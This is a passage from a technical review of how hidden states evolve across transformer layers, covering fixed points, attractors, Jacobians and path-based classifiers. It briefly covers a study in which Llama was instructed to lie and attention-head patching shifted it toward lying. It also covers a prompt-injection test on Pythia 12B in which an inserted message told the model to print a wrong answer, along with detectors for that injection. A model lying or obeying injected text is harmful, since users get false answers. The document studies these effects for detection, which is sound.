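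If the two layers that pull the state toward (0, 3) and (3, 0) form a loop, for example, then from any starting point the state at the end of each pass approaches (2, 1), and the state in the middle approaches (1, 2). A logit lens applied after each layer would keep switching between "dog" and "cat", even though the loop has reached a fixed point.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that when a loop of any length reaches a fixed point, each layer in it has its own fixed point. They then ran four looped models on 256 school maths problems and measured how far the hidden states after each pass were from those after 128 passes. Huginn, a converted Llama model and Parcae settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance must be zero at pass 128 in every model, so only how quickly it shrinks is informative. In a separate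 test, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, some because their hidden states followed orbits.

Ouro differs from the other three in that they feed the original input back into the loop at every pass, which Blayney and colleagues call input injection. In randomly initialised models, they found that input injection produced stable fixed points with most types of normalisation, though not with Ouro's. Without it, no type was stable. A model with one number as its state helps to explain this:

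x_{t+1} = a·x_t + e

Here e is the input and a is the share of the old state the model keeps. If a is 0.5 and e is 1, the state goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. If a is 1, the state grows by 1 on every pass and never settles. For a state with many coordinates, a is a matrix, and its spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) must be below 1 for the state to settle. The spectral radius was between 0.24 and 0.52 in four trained models. However, the analysis does not strictly apply to Huginn, which normalises the stream itself.

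An ordinary pre-LN transformer keeps all of the old state, as if a were 1, so any contraction has to come from the updates. Strong contraction could also do harm. An ordinary transformer receives its input only once, so if its layers pulled all states to the same point, they would erase the prompt. With input injection, the fixed point can depend on the prompt even when it doesn't depend on the loop's starting state.

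A residual stream that keeps growing can also look as if it is converging. In the randomly initialised pre-LN models without input injection, the stream grew without limit, so each update became small relative to the stream and the cosine similarity between passes was high. Blayney and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence. Growth could also explain high cosine similarity between the later layers of an ordinary pre-LN model.

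In the looped models, the logit lens's accuracy on school science questions generally rose toward the end of each pass. In Ouro, which has no separate output layers after the loop, accuracy fell and then rose again within later passes. Blayney and colleagues infer that the early layers convert the state out of the form that the unembedding can decode, and later layers convert it back. In Huginn, trained probes became more accurate for about ten passes and then levelled off.

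Layers within a pass also differed in how widely they spread their attention. In models other than Huginn, this layer-by-layer pattern usually resembled that of a comparable ordinary transformer. A loop can therefore improve its state from pass to pass while its layers do different jobs within each pass.

Different tokens can take different numbers of passes to settle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled once its hidden state changes by less than 2% per pass. The number of passes needed was only weakly related to the token's position in the text (correlation 0.14), and later tokens could settle before earlier ones. The complete state includes the hidden states of all tokens and the keys and values that the loop stores for attention, so it can still be changing after one token has settled.

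In looped models, stability also predicts whether performance holds up when the model runs for more passes than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, setting the share of the old state that the model keeps to values from 0.25 to 1. With a value of 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose when they ran the model for more than 16 passes. With lower values that kept the model stable, perplexity stayed consistent. Because they changed little else, this is good evidence that stability made the difference.

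*Solve the Loop* (2026) builds the idea into the architecture. Its Attractor Models draft an output vector, refine it until it is close to a fixed point, and then decode it. Reaching a fixed point doesn't make an answer correct. The example loop ends each pass on "cat" even if the right word is "dog", and Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

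The converted Llama model is the closest link to ordinary transformers because it began as one, Llama 3.2 1B. Its developers then trained it to run six of its layers in a loop with input injection. Its fixed points show that layers from an ordinary model can learn to converge, but not that they would have converged before the conversion.

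## Do hidden states follow orbits or return to attractors?

Neuroscientists often describe the activity of many neurons as a path through a space of possible states. Fernando and Guitchounts used methods from neuroscience to look for both orbits and attractors in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on 1,000 short passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and recorded the hidden state at the last token before every attention block and every MLP. The model has 32 layers, so each passage gave a path of 64 states.

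### Correlations between neighbouring states

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated how strongly each of the 4,096 coordinates' values in one state correlated, across passages, with its values in the next. The correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They call this continuity unexpected because the architecture gives individual coordinates no special role.

An additive stream produces such continuity whichever axes we choose. Suppose a coordinate starts at zero and every block adds an independent random number with the same variance. The correlation between its values after n and n + 1 additions is √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.82 for n = 2, 0.95 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 50. In this baseline, which is not from the paper, correlations are high and rise with depth even though no block responds to the others.

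The distance between successive states was about constant in the early layers and grew later, mostly in the last third of the model. The cosine similarity between successive states also rose, so the state moved further at each step but changed direction less. Both can happen if the state's norm grows.

Fernando and Guitchounts also report that mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. They suggest that the model redistributes information. But their formula adds up probability densities without multiplying by the spacing between the points. If a coordinate's values spread out tenfold in both states and the number of points stays the same, the densities and the result both become 100 times lower, although the true mutual information doesn't change. Activations grew at the same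 depths, so if the code follows the printed formula, the fall may only reflect that growth.

### Counting rotations

Fernando and Guitchounts looked for orbits by plotting each coordinate's value against its gradient, the rate at which it changes from state to state. The path in this plot made an average of 10.74 rotations over the 64 states. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the average was about zero. They compare the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that a system would repeat forever if undisturbed but leaves after the slightest push.

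However, any series that rises and falls tends to circulate in a plot of gradient against value, even if it doesn't follow an orbit. A share price would do so, for example. While the value rises, its gradient is positive, so the path is in the upper half of the plot and moves right. While the value falls, the path is in the lower half and moves left. The path therefore tends to go clockwise. Take the repeating series 0, 1, 0, −1, and let the gradient be half the difference between the next value and the previous one. The gradients are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the four points form a clockwise loop.

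A count of 10.74 rotations does not require an orbit, because random steps can produce about as many. If each step of the series is an independent random number from the same bell-shaped distribution, the path makes √2/8 of a rotation, or about 0.18, at each change of direction. A series of 64 values has 62 changes of direction, which gives about 11 rotations. This calculation is not in the paper either. Real updates vary in size and are not independent, so the close match is probably partly luck.

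Shuffling is a weak control because it removes all serial order, including the kind found in a random series. A shuffled series still rises and falls, so it would circulate again if the researchers recalculated its gradients. The count near zero therefore suggests that they shuffled each value together with its old gradient, which breaks the link between the gradient and the direction of movement. A stricter control would flip the signs of randomly chosen updates and add all the updates up again, which would keep the size of every step but remove any coordination between layers. An untrained model would be another useful comparison.

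Unlike orbits, the paths also didn't return to where they started. They often spiralled outward and circled several different centres. How a coordinate changes next depends on the other 4,095 coordinates and on the other tokens, not just on its own value and gradient. Fernando and Guitchounts left the orbits out of a shorter version of the paper that appeared later in 2025.

### Moving a state and watching where it goes

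Fernando and Guitchounts tested for attractors by setting the hidden state to chosen values and tracking how it moved. They pooled the states from all passages and layers and found the two directions in which they varied most. They then laid out a grid, typically of 10 by 10 points, in the plane formed by these directions. They converted each point into a full hidden state by adding its two components to the average of the pooled states. They inserted this state at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 while the model processed the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The plots show the direction in which the state moved over the next 12 blocks, or six layers.

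According to the abstract of the first paper, the attractor-like behaviour occurs in the lower layers. The experiment itself gave a different pattern, and the shorter version reports a third:

| Layer of the move | First paper | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highly variable paths, often ending far from the normal one | A pull toward the original position |
| 7 | More robust recovery | A pull toward the original position |
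| 15 and 23 | More robust recovery | Systematic movement, but not toward the original position |
| 31 | Even more drastic effects than at layer 0 | Systematic movement, but not toward the original position |

The two versions agree about recovery only at layer 7. They may disagree elsewhere partly because they define a return differently. The first version compares the moved state with the normal path, while the shorter version tests whether the state goes back to its original position. An undisturbed state keeps moving, so a state that returned to its original position six layers later would be behind the normal path. Neither version reports how large the recovery was.

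The moved states are also unlike any that the model produces, because they differ from the average state in only two directions, while natural states differ from it in thousands. Substituting one would erase almost everything the original state contained about the sentence, even if the grid point lay exactly on the normal path. The average also mixes states from all depths, and late states have much larger norms than early ones. At layer 0, the substituted state's norm may be so large that the small updates of the first few layers can hardly move it. This could explain the poor recovery there even if all layers were equally stable.

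A return within the plane may have little to do with the sentence. The researchers chose the two directions from all layers together, so they may mostly reflect depth, and the average path through the plane is indeed consistent. A moved state that rejoins this path is where hidden states usually are at that depth. To test whether it has also recovered its information about the sentence, the researchers would have to compare the model's next-token predictions with and without the move.

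Attention could also bring the state back, even if the layers had no tendency to do so without information from earlier tokens. If the researchers replaced only the last token's state, the states at earlier positions would still contain information from the original sentence, and attention heads could copy it. The earlier tokens would then act like the input that some looped models feed back in at every pass.

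Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge several of these limits. They write that moving states around the plane may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping states between inputs. They studied only the last token, and they mention similar preliminary results for another model, Gemma 2, but don't show them. In the shorter version of the paper, they call the finding preliminary and leave open whether it comes from the architecture or from training.

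### How a growing stream hides a disturbance

A disturbance can lose its influence even if no layer corrects it. In the three-word example, the state goes from (1, 0) to (1, 3). If we move the starting state to (1, 1) and the layers add the same vectors, the final state is (1, 4). The distance between the original and moved states stays at 1, but the angle between them falls from 45 degrees to about 4. Since the model normalises the state before decoding it, the disturbance hardly affects the prediction.

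In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured the length of the residual stream in several families of models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as long. A disturbance at layer 5 that stayed the same size would therefore end up about a fifth as large relative to the stream.

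Heimersheim and Turner calculated that the residual stream would grow much more slowly than it does if the blocks' outputs were uncorrelated with it. They also fed random inputs of a fixed size into the MLPs and found that the outputs grew from layer 30 to layer 43 at about the same rate as in normal use, so at least part of the growth is built into the weights.

Their favoured explanation, which they call a guess, is that the growth lets the model get rid of old information. To delete a vector, a block has to subtract exactly the right amount, but it receives only a normalised copy of the stream, so it can't easily tell how much that is. It is simpler to make all new vectors 4.5% larger and let the old ones fade. If they are right, the model becomes less sensitive to earlier disturbances, but the state does not return to its normal path.

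Heimersheim and Turner were surprised to find that in some EleutherAI models, the norm of the residual stream decreased over part of the network. These models could help separate the two explanations. If perturbed states recovered just as well where the norm does not grow, dilution could not explain the recovery.

### Disturbances that resemble normal states

Fernando and Guitchounts suggest swapping states between inputs. This technique is called activation patching, and many researchers have used it for other purposes. The results of that work count against a general tendency for displaced states to return to their normal path. In the Eiffel Tower example, patching changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". If later layers pulled every displaced state back, the patch would have had no lasting effect.

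In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements as true or false, either honestly or by lying. During honest runs, they replaced the activations of selected attention heads with their averages from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the shift toward lying, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. A model can therefore be insensitive to one disturbance but change its answer in response to another.

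The model could still have several attractors, one for each answer, with patching moving the state from one to another. A researcher could test this by mixing the "Rome" and "Paris" states in varying proportions and patching the mixtures into the middle of the model. With two attractors, the later states should gather around two points and switch from one to the other at a threshold, so a mixture with 20% "Paris" should end up near the pure "Rome" state. Without attractors, the later states could stay spread out between the pure states. The researcher would have to measure this in the hidden states, because the softmax can turn even a gradual change in the logits into a fairly sudden change in the probabilities.

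*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found that layers at every depth stretch very small disturbances along some directions, but only a few directions persist through all the layers.

### The shape of undisturbed paths

Paths that stay close together can look like evidence of an attractor. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided Thoreau's *Walden* into pieces of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each piece through a 24-layer GPT-2. The paths clustered tightly around a common route. At each layer, the 256 most important of the 1,024 directions were enough to recover most of the predicted distribution.

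The bundle also stretched further with each layer, whereas an attractor would draw its paths together. Sequences of random tokens took a similar route, but a linear classifier could distinguish them from real text at every layer, so they did not merge with the main bundle. The common route depends on training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were almost straight and parallel. When the researchers randomised only the second half of the trained model, the states stopped moving along the route there and only spread out.

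Sarfati and colleagues also describe the bundle's movement as a rotation and a stretch plus random noise. A linear classifier could barely distinguish the positions this description predicted from the real ones (46% to 61% accuracy). But they calculated the rotation and stretch for each target layer from the real positions at that layer, so the predicted positions would have the same spread in every direction as the real ones whatever the layers did. Predicting individual paths is a better test. The prediction errors depended only on the target layer, so positions at layer 21 were predicted no better from layer 20 than from layer 5. If states followed a smooth flow, a prediction one layer ahead should be much more accurate than one 16 layers ahead.

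In the experiments on lying, the paths of single prompts started close together and began to diverge around layer 9, depending on the instruction and whether the model followed it. Yang and colleagues plotted the paths along directions chosen to distinguish these cases, so some separation was inevitable, but its timing was not. They also report a "rotation" of the direction that separates true from false statements, which is different from hidden states moving around an orbit. This direction is about the same in honest and lying runs at first, but in later layers it points almost the opposite way in lying runs.

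The shape of a path can also leave out information that matters for the prediction. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the movement from layer to layer does not fully determine the computation. In the three-word example, the same movement leads to different predictions from different starting positions. Adding (0, 2) to (1, 0) gives (1, 2), where "dog" ranks first, but adding it to (5, 0) gives (5, 2), where "cat" ranks first.

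### Straightening from word to word

Some results concern paths from token to token rather than from layer to layer. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took the states of all the tokens in a sentence at one layer and measured the angle between each step and the next, which is zero for a straight path. They proposed that straighter paths make the next state easier to predict, because a model can continue in the same direction.

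In GPT-2 XL, the average angle over 8,408 sentences fell from the early layers to the middle ones, and for some sentences it rose again in later layers. It did not fall systematically in an untrained model. The drop was larger in larger models, and a small model trained on 1 million words showed hardly any. When the model continued a sentence itself, the result was straighter than the human original.

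This is good evidence that training changes how successive tokens relate to each other at a given layer, but not that one token's path through the layers gets straighter. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless list this study in their 2026 paper among analyses of trajectories through depth. In 2025 they found that paths through the layers of Llama straightened, but only after compressing every state to two numbers. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measures straightening across tokens and through layers separately, and finds that both briefly increase at the ends of sentences.

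Angles between steps also need a baseline. If the states were independent random points, the average cosine similarity between successive steps would be about −0.5, because a step away from an unusual point tends to reverse the step that led to it. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) followed the final-layer states of two Llama models as they wrote out their reasoning, and found an average of about −0.4 in law, science, code and maths. Anderson concludes that reasoning is inherently oscillatory and does not flow smoothly toward attractors. But the measured paths zigzag slightly less than unrelated points would, so the value gives no reason to infer an oscillation.

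### What would count as a return?

A convincing test needs a measure that dilution cannot affect. Let h(l) be the normal state at layer l and h′(l) the disturbed one. The ratio

c = ‖h′(m) − h′₀(m)‖ / ‖h′(l) − h′₀(l)‖

compares the gap at a later layer m with the original gap, where h′₀ stands for the normal state h. If the later layers add exactly what they would have added anyway, c is 1, however long the stream becomes. A value below 1 means that the layers have reduced the gap, and a value above 1 means that they have widened it. In the example with the states (1, 0) and (1, 1), c is 1 although the angle almost disappears.

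The researcher should measure this gap across all coordinates and also compare the final predictions. The disturbances should cover many directions and sizes, and include both small random vectors and differences between real states from other prompts. If the gap shrinks in some directions and grows in others, the layers at most keep the state within a channel along which it can still move, rather than returning it to a point.

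If only the last token's state is changed, attention can restore it from the earlier tokens, so the researcher should also disturb every position. Removing a component could trigger self-repair, which might reduce the gap between the disturbed and original states even if they don't generally converge after other disturbances. Comparing the results with those from an untrained model of the same architecture would show how much of the effect comes from training.

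Even a ratio well below 1 would show only that the states contract between two particular layers. The term "attractor" would add to this description only if researchers could use the ratio to predict something new. For example, they could measure it on one set of prompts and use it to predict how large an edit must be to change the model's answer on another set.

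## Do simple models of the layer-to-layer step explain or predict anything?

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so it would take thousands of runs to disturb it in every direction at every layer. For very small disturbances, one matrix per layer gives the result for all directions at once. This matrix is the layer's Jacobian, J. Multiplying J by a small change in the layer's input gives the change in its output. Since a layer adds its update to its input,

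J = I + R

The identity matrix I carries the disturbance past the layer unchanged, and R gives the change in the layer's own update. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed these matrices for every layer of three language models. Other researchers have fitted simpler linear maps to the layers, or trained classifiers on the whole path of hidden states.

### How to read a Jacobian

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches disturbances. The largest and smallest singular values are the greatest and least lengths that a disturbance of length 1 can have after the matrix is applied. Eigenvalues describe directions that the matrix rescales without turning. If a direction has an eigenvalue of 0.5, the layer halves disturbances along it. When eigenvalues come in a complex pair, such as 0.9 ± 0.3i, the matrix rescales disturbances within a plane and also rotates them, here by about 18 degrees.

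Eigenvalues describe the effect of applying the same matrix many times, but a transformer applies each layer only once. Suppose a layer turns the state (x, y) into (x, y + 2x). Its singular values are 2.41 and 0.41, so a single pass can more than double a disturbance, even though both its eigenvalues are 1, which suggests no growth or shrinkage. If the next layer turns (x, y) into (x + 2y, y), its eigenvalues are also both 1, yet the two layers together have eigenvalues of 5.83 and 0.17. To follow a disturbance through the stack, we have to multiply the layers' Jacobians together.

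Effective rank summarises how evenly a matrix stretches different directions. If p_i is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

It is 10 if ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if a single value is far larger than all the others combined.

### From early layers to late ones

Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText-2 passages. For OLMo, they also analysed a version from partway through training and one from step 0, when all the weights were still random. The step-0 version has the same architecture as the finished model, so differences between them come from training.

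One of their measures, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 directions in which the results come out. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which stretches disturbances along the directions they already have, and about 0.016 if the two sets of directions are unrelated. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The averages for each part of the network were:

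| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a shift from rotation-dominated early layers to near-symmetric late ones. They call Llama's first five layers "near-pure rotators", although a pure rotation stretches every direction equally and the largest singular value in those layers is about a million times the smallest.

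Low self-alignment doesn't require rotation. For example, the layer that maps (x, y) to (x, y + 2x) reads the first coordinate and writes to the second, and it has only real eigenvalues. It stretches disturbances most when they lie 22.5 degrees from the first axis, and these come out at 67.5 degrees. Its self-alignment for this direction is therefore 0.5, the chance level in two dimensions. Low values in early layers are thus better evidence that these layers write to different directions from those they read than evidence of rotation.

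The near-symmetry of the late layers comes mostly from the identity matrix I. Over Llama's layers, the size of R, the layer's own contribution, fell from 0.963 to 0.518 of the size of J (measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries). If R is unrelated to I, it shrank from about 3.6 to about 0.6 times the size of I. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed I, the self-alignment of what remained stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The layers' own contributions are therefore far from symmetric, and the total looks symmetric only because I makes up more of it. Fernando and Guitchounts instead write that this result rules out the identity as the explanation for the rising symmetry.

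R declines partly because of normalisation. As the residual stream grows, normalisation makes a disturbance of fixed size smaller in each block's input. The stream growth that Heimersheim and Turner measured in GPT-2 would therefore reduce R even if late layers responded to their normalised input as strongly as early ones.

In an untrained OLMo, the late layers were already nearly symmetric, with a self-alignment of 0.98. Training lowered self-alignment at every depth, most of all in the middle. The paper's abstract describes the whole gradient across depth as learned, but the main text more accurately attributes it to both architecture and training. The comparison used only one set of random weights for OLMo, and there was no untrained control for Llama or Gemma.

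All these Jacobians also leave out the rest of the text. Fernando and Guitchounts fed each hidden state into its layer as if it were the only token. Attention then gives that token all its weight, whatever the query and key are. In a real sentence, a head may give most of its weight to other tokens, and a disturbance can change that distribution. The measurements therefore describe the MLPs more faithfully than attention and don't cover effects on later tokens.

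### Do complex eigenvalues mean rotation?

About 98% of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues came in complex conjugate pairs in every model and at every layer. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotation at every depth.

A matrix of random numbers would have almost the same percentage of complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub showed in 1994 that a large n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. For Llama's Jacobians, n = 4,096, so about 51 eigenvalues would be real and 98.8% complex. For Gemma's, n = 2,560 and 98.4% would be complex. Adding the identity matrix increases every eigenvalue by 1, which leaves these percentages unchanged. The observed 98% is therefore not evidence that the layers have learned to rotate anything.

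The percentage also doesn't measure how far the disturbances rotate. Fernando and Guitchounts counted an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part was larger than a millionth. By this rule, 1 + 0.00001i is complex, although it rotates a disturbance by less than a thousandth of a degree. In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues after the first layer were tightly clustered around 1, so those layers hardly rotated or rescaled anything, while in the trained version they spread out widely. Comparing the angles of the eigenvalues with those of random matrices of the same size would be a better way to measure rotation.

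The result also depends on which linear map researchers choose. Fernando and Guitchounts note that Jacobs and colleagues (2026) fitted a single map to averaged hidden states in an image model and found eigenvalues close to the positive real axis, which means the map involves almost no rotation.

### How many directions reach the output?

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied all of Llama's layer Jacobians together and found that the product had an effective rank of 6.7, compared with 436 for the last layer alone. For Gemma's 42 layers, the product's effective rank was 5.9. For OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 after.

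They infer that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive the whole network, and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from embedding to output. But the other directions can persist even when the effective rank is low. A matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only 1.06 (about 20 if the factor is 100), although every disturbance arrives at its original size or larger. The measurement shows that the trained stack amplifies a few directions much more than the rest. The rest may still matter if the output is sensitive enough to them.

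The figure of 326 for the untrained model is probably too low. To save computation, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values when they multiplied the Jacobians of Llama and OLMo, so no result could exceed 512. A full calculation for the untrained OLMo's last layer alone gave about 4,006. The drop from 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight, not the two orders of magnitude they report, though the true drop is probably larger.

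Since random initial weights can be small, an untrained layer may stretch directions evenly just because it hardly changes the state. Another experiment partly addresses this. Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into a part that contains its eigenvalues and a remainder that moves disturbances from some directions to others. For the layer that turns (x, y) into (x, y + 2x), the first part is the identity and the remainder is the 2x. They changed only the remainder and multiplied the matrices again:

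| Effective rank of the whole stack | Llama | OLMo, trained | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original remainder | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| Remainder removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| Random numbers of the same total size | 216 | 349 | – |

This calculation gave slightly different values for the unchanged models. Random numbers of the same size stretched directions far more evenly, so the narrowing depends on the pattern that training produced, not just on larger weights. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with step 0. However, Fernando and Guitchounts altered only the product of matrices and didn't run a model with the altered layers, so the experiment cannot support their statement that this structure is central to the stream's computations.

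They also tested whether each layer responds mainly to what the previous layer amplifies. In Llama, the overlap between one layer's 64 leading output directions and the next layer's 64 leading input directions averaged 0.016, the same as chance. In the trained OLMo, the overlap for the layers' own contributions averaged 0.06 and reached 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. So layers in Llama don't mainly amplify the strongest effects of the layer before them. Neighbouring layers could still depend on each other through weaker directions, or through attention, which the measurement mostly leaves out.

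The paper's main attempt at prediction concerns individual coordinates. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped coordinates whose values rise and fall together across passages, then tested whether disturbing coordinates linked to several groups changes the layer's output more than disturbing others. This relationship was significant in none of the untrained OLMo's 32 layers, in 14 partway through training and in 24 at the end. In Gemma, it was positive in four of 42 layers and negative in 13. The results also depended heavily on the grouping method. Across four methods, the percentage of layers with a significant positive relationship ranged from 12.5% to 75% in the trained OLMo and from 3% to 50% in Llama. The study's main results use the method that gave the highest percentage in both models.

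Even a complete Jacobian describes only the effects of small disturbances. Suppose the state is (1, 0) and a neuron becomes active only if the first coordinate exceeds 1.5. The Jacobian at (1, 0) gives the neuron no effect, which is correct if we add 0.1 to that coordinate but wrong if we add 1. Copying a hidden state from a sentence about Paris into one about Rome could activate or silence many neurons. Researchers could test when a Jacobian becomes inaccurate by applying disturbances of increasing size and comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones.

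### Are the layers nearly linear?

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted one linear map to many layers at once instead of computing a Jacobian for each. Koopman theory represents a nonlinear system by a linear operator on functions of its state. They approximated such an operator with dynamic mode decomposition, which finds the matrix that best maps each state to the next. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they ran 100 prompts through Qwen2.5-3B and fitted a single matrix to the steps between all 36 layers.

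On average, the predictions missed the next state by 18% of its length. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.99 between layers 3 and 33, −0.04 for the first layer and 0.73 for the last. The pattern was similar in six other Qwen and Llama models. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the layers are nearly linear except near the input and output. They cite similar evidence from *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev and colleagues, 2024), which found that the hidden states of adjacent layers match almost perfectly after a linear alignment, with a similarity of about 0.99.

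These scores are less impressive than they look, because a layer's output is its input plus an update. Kayal and Dashti define the score as 1 minus the squared relative error. If the update is perpendicular to the input and a tenth as long, predicting that the output equals the input would score 0.99.

A layer can also score well even if its update is not linear at all. Suppose a layer turns a number x into x + 0.1|x|, and that positive and negative inputs are equally common. The best linear prediction of the next state is x, which scores 0.99 but captures nothing of the update, 0.1|x|. To test whether layers compute something nearly linear, researchers have to predict the updates instead of the states.

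On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti compared their map with a prediction of no change. The average error was 0.190 for the map and 0.245 for no change, so the map captured something beyond the skip connection. The averages cover all the layers, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the middle ones. Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear method, but its lowest error was 0.64, much worse than predicting no change. The method fitted badly, so its result doesn't show that the layers are linear.

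One matrix fits about 30 layers mostly because those layers all pass on the state, so the fit is weak evidence that they repeat the same step. Kayal and Dashti gave the map the true state before each prediction, so its errors could not build up. A harder test would be to start from the state at layer 3 and apply the map 30 times. Researchers could also replace one layer of the model with its linear map and measure perplexity. The map would have to do better than deleting the layer, which is the same as predicting no change, because Lad and colleagues found that deleting a middle layer often does little harm.

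The linear maps did identify what a text was about. Kayal and Dashti fitted a matrix to each subject's prompts and represented the subject by the matrix's 50 most important directions. For 72% of subjects, the most similar subject belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% expected by chance. When they fitted separate matrices to two halves of a subject's prompts, they could match the halves 97% of the time. They interpret some similarities, such as that between machine learning and econometrics, as shared computation.

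The average hidden state of each subject might have worked just as well. Biology questions and history questions contain different words, so their hidden states lie in different places regardless of what the layers do next. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with a static description like this. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether their method identifies how the model processes a subject or only where that subject's hidden states lie.

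### Does the whole path predict more than one state?

The same comparison is needed for any method that reads the whole path. Belrose and colleagues tested prompt injection on Pythia 12B by adding a message that told the model to print a randomly chosen wrong answer. They compared detectors that used the tuned lens's answer probabilities at every layer with a baseline that used only the middle layer's hidden state.

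The table gives the score of the better path detector for each task, where 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Path of answer probabilities | Middle layer only |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 (each) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The path was clearly better on one task and worse on two. It also contained much less information. For tasks with two possible answers, it had one number per layer, while the middle layer's state had thousands of coordinates. The path is a compact summary, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer it as a detector.

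A more direct test of the path would use only the answer probabilities from the last layer. On BoolQ, the added message reduced the model's accuracy from 67.1% to 0%, so the final probabilities may have been unusual enough to reveal the message. The message also had almost the same wording every time, so a method could have scored well by recognising the wording, without detecting a change in how the model answered.

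### Judging answers from the layers' updates

Damirchi and colleagues tried to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a question followed by one of the possible answers, and recorded every layer's update at every token. They then used an LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step, to classify the answer as right or wrong from these updates. They compared the LSTM with a linear probe on the middle-layer state at the last token. To see whether each method generalized, they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on eight others.

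The LSTM did better on average for all eight training sets they used, by between 0.8 and 11.7 percentage points. But it differed from the probe in several ways at once: it was nonlinear, it read every token, and it read every layer. Further tests separate some of these differences. The table gives the average accuracy on the other benchmarks, in percent, with one column for each training set:

| Input to the classifier | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
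|---|---|---|---|
| One state (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Updates of one layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| Updates of all layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| Updates of all layers, all tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| States after all layers, all tokens | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Updates of all layers, without their order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

In this experiment, the states from several layers predicted more than the state from one well-chosen layer. With only one layer, the LSTM was no better than the linear probe, so its flexibility and access to more tokens don't explain the improvement by themselves. Choosing a better layer for the probe doesn't explain it either, because using the best layer instead of the middle one raised the probe's average over all nine benchmarks by only 0.9 to 2.1 points for the three training sets in the table, still well below the LSTM.

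However, the updates had no consistent advantage over the states. The states worked better after training on ARC-Challenge, equally well after training on ARC-Easy, and worse after training on OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues argue that updates remove fixed information about the wording and show the process of reasoning. But an LSTM can learn to add up the updates, which gives each later state minus the starting state.

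They infer from the last row that the order of the updates matters. The classifier in that row processed every update the same way and averaged the results, so it had no information about which layer each update came from. A better control would be an LSTM that reads the layers in a scrambled order, the same for every answer. If it did as well as it does with the layers in order, the classifier would need information about which layer is which, but not a continuous path through them.

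The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This result also needs checking, because the LSTM scored only 85.1% when trained on BoolQ itself. Without BoolQ, the LSTM's lead over the probe after training on ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

### Adding the position to the path

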